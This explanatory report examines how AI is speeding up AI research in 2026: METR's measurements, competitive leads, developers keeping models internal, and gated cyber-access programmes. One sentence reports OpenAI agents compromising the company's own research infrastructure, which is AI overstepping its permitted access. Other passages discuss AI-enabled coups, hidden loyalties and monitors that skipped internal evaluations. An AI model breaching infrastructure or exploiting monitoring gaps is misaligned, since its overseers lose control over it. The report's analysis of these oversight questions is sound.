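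So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The data also have a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four firms in every year. But Epoch AI, also relying on press reports, concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which contradicts that ratio. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort their second estimate.

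Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which is a reason for optimism about the loop in the first version but not in the second. If an algorithm halves the compute an experiment needs, it also lets the developer train a frontier model twice as large in effective terms, so the developer can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. To get around this limit, developers would have to learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but AI systems might be better at it than human researchers.

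In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its newest class of models, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, which suggests that chips were scarce and that researchers had many other experiments waiting for them.

Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that may be in short supply: human labour for whatever AI can't yet do, compute to run the AI researchers, compute for the final training run, and data. Davidson raises the possibility that some algorithms only work, or only show their worth, in models larger than any trained so far. If so, a developer with excellent AI researchers but no new chips would never find them.

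### A three-month lead, worked through

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower and both have been improving at the same pace. The leader automates its research and from then on moves *k* times as fast. Three months later the follower automates too and gets the same speed-up. In the meantime the leader has made 3*k* months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the follower has only just reached the leader's starting point. With *k* at 10, measured in months of old-pace progress since the point of automation:

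| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The lag between the two companies remains three months on the calendar, but the capability gap grows from three months of progress at the old pace to 30 months, then stays there because both companies are moving at the same speed. If *k* were 2, the gap would settle at six months, which is noticeable but not obviously decisive.

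If the loop accelerates, the gap keeps growing. Suppose each company's pace doubles every three months after it automates, from 10 to 20 to 40 times the old pace. With the follower still three months behind on the calendar, the gap is 30 months of old-pace progress after the first three months, 60 after six and 120 after nine. If diminishing returns instead halve the pace every three months, the gap shrinks from 30 months to 15 and then to 7.5. If the pace stays at 10 times the old one but software has a hard limit 40 months of old-pace progress beyond the starting point, the leader reaches the limit in month four and the follower in month seven, after which the lead depends on chips.

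Chips can matter well before that. A follower with less compute might speed up only fivefold. It would then take until month nine to reach the leader's month-three level, so the calendar lag would double to six months and keep growing. Whether the leader also has the most chips may therefore matter as much as who automates first.

Copying the leader shortens the calendar lag. If the follower learns the leader's methods and cuts the lag from three months to one, a gap of 30 falls to 10. Stealing the model's weights can close the gap almost completely if the thief has enough chips to run the stolen model as a research staff. Distillation transfers only part of the model's ability. The leader can also lose its advantage by selling the model that does its research, because the follower can then buy much of the same speed-up.

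At ten times the old pace, a three-day delay is equivalent to losing a month of progress at the old pace. This makes secrecy more valuable to the leader and theft more valuable to everyone else. Mistakes also set developers back further. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In the example, a two-week pause would set the leader back by nearly five months of progress at the old pace.

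### What developers and outsiders measured in 2026

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where the nonprofit METR had staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

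Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. The index also mostly covers well-specified tasks. Those are easier to score than deciding what is worth researching, and AI may be improving faster at them.

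METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. METR thought other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. Such causes can have large effects. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. The change coincided with several new training practices.

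Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, which would mean Anthropic thinks its rivals would gain from knowing how it works. Released models alone would also have been a poor guide to the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

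Anthropic's public account was more cautious. In August it called the speed-up from AI significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a factor of 2 plausible, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

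A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities grow through both software and training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps its old pace, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally (σ of 1), tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the labour increase is between fourfold and ninefold, then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster.

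Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, but that report deserves little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

Davidson concludes that the Anthropic result rules out strong versions of the argument that compute will bottleneck software progress. If σ were 0.5, with labour and compute equally weighted, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace of software progress. The result does not rule out a bottleneck that starts to limit progress somewhat later, which Davidson has always considered the most plausible kind.

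By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, the month of its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

In late November, however, the laboratory attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. The October and November statements could both be accurate. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find, so a developer needs ever more effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the additional effort. The November statement is harder to establish than the October one because it concerns the causes of progress rather than its rate.

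OpenAI has published more about its researchers' use of AI than about the results. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that people worked. Usage had recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That rate can't last long, because after a year a researcher who began at $600 a day would be using about $2.5 million a day.

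These figures measure an input. A researcher might run ten agents and throw away most of what they produce. OpenAI also found that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its compute had also grown. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

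Epoch AI tested planning and discovery more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked recent frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. This is a single comparison, but it tests the part of research that coding statistics don't measure. AI may be able to double a laboratory's pace while people supply the ideas, and still be far from doing the research without them.

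Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned compute as a limit. People at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

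The study contains less evidence about a lasting lead than its abstract suggests. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews, compared with 18 for the general worry that automated research would amplify every other risk. One participant expected the first company to automate AI research to control the future of AI permanently. In three interviews, participants doubted that any developer could keep its advantage, because employees leave, spies steal and rivals make the same discoveries. The researchers invited 182 people, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before nearly all the progress that METR measured.

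### What would make a lead last

A speed-up alone does not make a lead last. If every major developer gets the same speed-up a few months apart, the capability gap widens once and then holds steady, and each follower still reaches the leader's present level after the same delay. To stay ahead for good, a leader needs AI-driven research to keep accelerating, or enough extra chips to move faster than followers who have also automated. It also has to keep its methods and weights secret for long enough, and software must still have a lot of room for improvement.

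The 2026 evidence supports the first part of this story much better than the rest. AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, probably by a good deal, and Anthropic's pace of progress may have roughly doubled. If it did double while DeepMind's stayed flat, Anthropic would gain a year of progress on DeepMind every year, measured at the old pace. But METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included, which is a reason for caution in comparing the two companies. A speed-up at one company also doesn't establish that the speed-up will grow.

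There are good reasons to doubt that the lead will grow for long on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of *r*, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, fall on both sides of 1, and researchers still dispute how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress. Even without acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. A company three months behind would then trail by as much progress as used to take six to nine months. Such a gap would not put one company permanently in charge, but it might be enough for the leader to find and exploit flaws in other people's software before they have the tools to repair them.

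Whether the leading firm can widen its lead probably depends most on whether it sells access to its strongest research model. Selling access would help pay for chips, but it would speed up rivals too. Half of the interviewed researchers with a clear view expected the firm to keep the model to itself, which would mean giving up revenue that it may need for its next data centre.

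## Capability that developers keep for their own use

A developer can keep its best model to itself by never putting it on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "internal deployment" for systems that only their developer can use. Every frontier model is used internally for a time, at least for testing. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most capable systems to remain internal, possibly for as long as they are in use.

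### Holding back without refusing anyone

The simplest way for a developer to keep a capability for its own use is to delay releasing the model. Its staff use the new model while customers keep paying for the old one, and the customers may not know that the new one exists.

A developer can also sell a weaker version of a model it keeps for itself. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to keep their large models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, because the large models would cost too much to serve and rivals with access could distil them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer that sells only the small model is mainly protecting an advantage or responding to a lack of customers willing to pay for the large one.

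Even if customers have the same model, the developer can give its own projects far more compute per task. OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether solutions to these equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved in 88 hours that they can. In the successful group, about 10,000 AI agents working at once produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

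If all 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, but some probably joined later. The same system solved an easier problem, on the related Euler equations, with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. If cost is proportional to agent-hours, the Euler result cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, which a research grant might cover. Almost no university mathematician could have paid for the Navier–Stokes result, even if OpenAI had started selling the model the same day.

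### Reasons to keep a model and reasons to sell it

Developers delay release partly out of caution, since they need time to learn how a model could be misused. The researchers in the interview study mostly gave other reasons. In 12 of the 25 interviews, participants argued that selling a model that speeds up AI research would speed up competitors. Participants cited limited compute in 10 interviews, and the fear that others would copy or misuse the model in six.

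One participant estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, a developer should sell the compute only to a customer who will pay more than $1 million for it. A rival laboratory might pay that much, but a rival is the customer the developer least wants to supply. The same reasoning applies to any business the developer could enter, such as drug research. But the ratio should fall as the developer does more of its own research, because it will do the most valuable work first. The argument therefore supports keeping a large share of the compute, but not necessarily all of it.

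Developers also face financial pressure to sell access to their models, an argument that came up in 10 interviews. A start-up founder thought people overestimate the chance that developers will keep models secret, because these companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's huge compute commitments have since strengthened this argument.

A developer can earn revenue without selling its best model, as long as it sells something better than its competitors do. If it were six months ahead of the next best developer, it could sell a model that is one month ahead and keep its best model for its own use. It would lose customers by doing this if it were level with its rivals. Close competition is therefore probably the strongest pressure on developers to release their best models, and that pressure would weaken if one company pulled far ahead.

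Leaks and the pursuit of prestige do less to widen access. Insiders talk about their companies' models, and some interview participants described a culture of boasting about capabilities, but the public learns from a leak only that a model exists. Participants in seven interviews thought a government might intervene, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that tried to keep such a system for itself.

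Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected developers to keep research-capable models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, for example that Meta would be more open than OpenAI. Field and colleagues report that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Those 17 probably include people who expected only a partial shift. Neither number is very precise, because the sample is small and Anthropic's Claude helped sort the transcripts into categories.

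Events since the interviews have not clearly supported either side. The study asked about AI that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier models, a loose standard that developers' released systems arguably already meet. OpenAI sells Codex, a coding tool that its own team used in the Navier–Stokes work. The prediction that developers would keep such systems for internal use has held up better for each developer's newest model.

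### How long developers wait

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Comparable figures for later models are scarce because developers seldom disclose when their staff began using a model. The International AI Safety Report acknowledged in 2025 that very little was publicly known about internal deployments.

OpenAI said it began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August 2026 and set it to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, then switched to a further-trained version during the project. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the company was still working out how to make the model's mathematical abilities more widely available. On 6 October OpenAI released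 a large collection of results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers and reported the next day that the model itself was still unreleased.

OpenAI therefore used the model for at least five weeks before any release. Because that is a minimum, it is unclear whether the wait has become longer or shorter since GPT-4. But OpenAI described the six months before GPT-4's release as preparation for it, whereas the 2026 model produced valuable results within days, when it was still being trained. Five weeks may be ample time for a developer that wants to make a discovery before others do.

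### Unreleased models at work in mathematics

Mathematical proofs are unusually good public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Since 1946, most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found better ones using algebraic number theory, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

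Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the OpenAI model as unavailable to the public. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, so it may well have been ahead of public models in other subjects too, where outsiders had no proofs to check. The results establish that unreleased models can do remarkable things. They provide little evidence of how often those models fail, because developers choose which successes to publish.

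A developer can let selected outsiders use an unreleased model. For example, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

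Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, welcomed the result. He wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that it ruled out speed-ups most researchers had not expected to exist. Four Stanford researchers had settled a special case in August, and by November they were reading PSI's proof and writing a shorter explanation for experts. PSI has not named the model it used. If developers make more such arrangements, a scientist's chance of being first could depend on a private connection to one of them.

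Competing developers seem to have much less of an advantage over one another than over researchers without access to their internal models. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds, which suggests that the companies worked separately. At least in this part of mathematics, neither company could have kept the result from the other for long.

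### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A company that sells research tools and also does research can end up competing with its own customers. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the equations of fluid flow for months. Buckmaster writes that they put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. On 7 September 2026 they announced that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

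Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. The method relied on an outside force acting on the fluid, and he knew of few others trying it. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used the pair's data, but he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions.

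OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and wanted to see whether its own could. But OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

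OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used a completely different one. The similarity is weak evidence of copying because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach. The official statement of the prize problem also includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI gave those versions to some groups of agents.

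The dispute over training data is harder to settle. OpenAI first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. If that is correct, it rules out Buckmaster's most valuable prompts, because the pair made their decisive progress in August, within those two months. The later statement does not address Alpöge's prompts or Buckmaster's earlier ones.

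The two sides also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster took Bubeck's question "Why would you ruin your career?" as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the wording but denied trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. He said the discussion was about who should write up OpenAI's proof, and that it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to do so. The Next Web could not verify either version.

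There is no public proof that OpenAI used the pair's work, but no independent party has confirmed that it didn't. According to The Next Web, it would help settle the question to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data, and to see the agents' logs.

Even OpenAI's own account gives customers some reason to worry. OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September and had a proof by 5 September, because it could direct an unreleased model and millions of dollars of compute at the problem. Bubeck says he wanted to offer the pair the internal model to finish the work themselves, but did not know how to handle giving it to a rival's employee. He also says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. If so, both sides had models that ordinary mathematicians could not buy.

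The pair were not shut out for long. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 20 November that Buckmaster and Alpöge had made heavy use of AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Alpöge had also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A mathematician without a colleague at a frontier developer would have found it much harder to recover.

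### Who has access inside the company

Most of a developer's staff may lack access to its internal models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how access could narrow until only a few executives or officials, or even one person, could use the most capable systems. Suppose a company fears theft and limits its newest model to a small group of employees. Its chief executive then demands exclusive use of some of the model's abilities, citing security or productivity, and obtains a version without the usual safeguards. Meanwhile, the company replaces some of its engineers with AI.

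In one of Forethought's examples, engineers want the AI that will replace senior staff to follow ethical rules as well as the law. Management argues that this would harm productivity, and the company trains the system to follow any legal instruction. An executive who wanted to misuse the system would then need less help from people who could refuse, resign or alert someone outside the company.

Each of these steps has an ordinary business reason, which makes the sequence believable. But Forethought's scenarios are hypothetical and require AI far more capable than anything available in 2025. Its argument also applies if several companies have equally good models, because only a few people inside each company could control the strongest version.

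Some security measures could make this problem worse. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to internal models, based on each person's needs and perhaps their security clearance. This should reduce theft and careless use, but it also reduces the number of employees who know what the model is doing. Forethought therefore recommends security that even senior executives cannot bypass. For example, a company could require a second department to approve any exception and keep a record that the executive cannot erase.

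Stix and colleagues also propose a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a separate team to enforce the rules. Forethought recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties (secret tendencies to serve one person) and wants developers to share capabilities with several independent parties. Laws requiring developers to disclose internal models could help outsiders check these arrangements. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards, but expects government oversight and technically enforced contract terms to be harder to remove because the leader cannot cancel them alone.

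Monitoring has not always covered internal use. Brown said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed systems and not during evaluations, so the company may have watched some of its newest models less closely than the ones it sold. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks in 2026, so an executive who wanted to use the strongest model in secret would have needed some staff to cooperate.

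## How developers grant, grade and withdraw access

A developer that sells hosted access can monitor its users and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that it can also limit how fast they use a model, update the safeguards, or retire the model. Any online service needs most of these powers, but they matter more when customers have no alternative.

### The instruments

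Prices and usage limits ration scarce compute and keep out people who can't pay. In April 2026 Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, its restricted cybersecurity model, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job that read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million would have cost $375. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists lower prices for a newer version, on which the same job costs $120.

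Identity checks let a developer refuse particular people and make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. An individual who applies for advanced security functions under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm, Persona, verifies businesses, and OpenAI then decides whether they are eligible.

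Developers also exclude whole countries. A company in a barred country can easily evade a ban based on location by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, unless the ban also covers ownership. In a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Buying access through a reseller is another way around a ban. Since 20 November, services that give users direct access to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval.

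A developer can refuse requests by topic by training the model to decline them, or by running separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic uses such safeguards to sell the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, where those safeguards seldom intervene. The difference is much larger for a cybersecurity team, and it depends on a setting that Anthropic controls.

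Contract terms restrict what customers can do with the results. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, forbid using its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic sells coding tools and a growing range of other products, so the clause, read literally, could cover many of its customers, and in practice Anthropic can choose which of them to enforce it against.

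As a last resort, a developer can close an account or remove some of its functions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw verified access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also suspends the advanced functions for an entire organisation if the organisation exceeds its permitted number of users. To detect misuse, Anthropic by default keeps users' messages to Mythos models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. A security team that uses these models to find its own weaknesses therefore usually has to leave a record of them with Anthropic.

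### Giving defenders a head start

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to publishing a model outright. As *MAIAM* summarises it, the developer offers capabilities through a controlled interface, so it can enforce rules about use, monitor users and revoke access. The developer then decides who may use the model and for what, rather than just whether to release it.

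In cybersecurity, the order in which people get access also matters. The same skill helps attackers and maintainers find software flaws, but a maintainer who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone who installs the update. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* applied this reasoning in a February 2026 pilot that combined identity checks with $10 million in credits for defenders. In a later action plan, OpenAI argued for getting the best cyber-capable models to trusted defenders quickly, while keeping the ability to monitor and intervene.

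How much early access helps defenders depends on how fast they can fix the flaws they find. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix 10 a month. If attackers get a comparable model six months after the maintainers do, 40 flaws will remain. Finding all 100 on the first day, rather than over several weeks, would hardly change that number. A similar program whose maintainers never got access may still have all 100 flaws.

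### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had lasted 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

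Anthropic chose the participants and named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The participants agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

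By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's best public model at the time. This is fairly good evidence that the restricted model could find flaws the public one could not, although the two versions of Firefox differed.

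Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how many of the serious flaws had reached each stage:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported a flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
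| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on without a human check because maintainers asked it to. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, so the finding that about nine in ten reports were real does not depend on Anthropic alone. Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws, and the 75 repaired are about 2% of that total. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, across all severities, maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them.

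Some fixes probably went uncounted, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design patches fast enough. Companies fixing their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For some defenders, then, more staff to write and test patches may have helped more than a better model.

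In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organisations whose code, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

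That made roughly 200 participants, although Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because a single repair protects all their customers, but it did nothing for a hospital that relies on a program its own staff wrote. Access may also have given participants an advantage over their commercial competitors. A smaller security company without it had to use weaker models to compete with participants such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

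*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal directive interrupted access in June and that partner lists came to need government approval. Anthropic nevertheless kept widening the programme. In August it began offering Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products and set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October, six months after drawing up the first list, it opened Mythos to applications from any qualifying security professional.

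### Daybreak and the published entry conditions

OpenAI began with a different principle. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI opened its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised clear, objective criteria for access and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

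OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic has three. Both companies publish their entry conditions:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Identity check, description of the work, secure sign-in |
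| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Evidence of relevant experience, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authorisation, in-depth review with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models | Identity or business check; a physical security key for individuals |
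| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on |

A small security team can qualify for the lower tiers. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and the company aims to decide within two days. The conditions for offensive work are much harder to meet, and a gifted newcomer may well meet none of them. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

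OpenAI has become more selective as its models have improved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during testing and combined them into a single attack. Daybreak Blue members can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. Even Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI warns that buying its services does not guarantee admission. It considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a subjective test that is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria. Anthropic has moved from a hand-picked list to published requirements, so the two programmes now look much more alike than they did in April.

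OpenAI's *Daybreak* also promises $1 billion of subsidised access over six months, for which local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others can register. Daybreak's open-source project has identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers have accepted. OpenAI and its partner Trail of Bits develop and test patches before maintainers review them, which should help with the shortage of repair capacity seen under Glasswing.

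### Cutting off competitors

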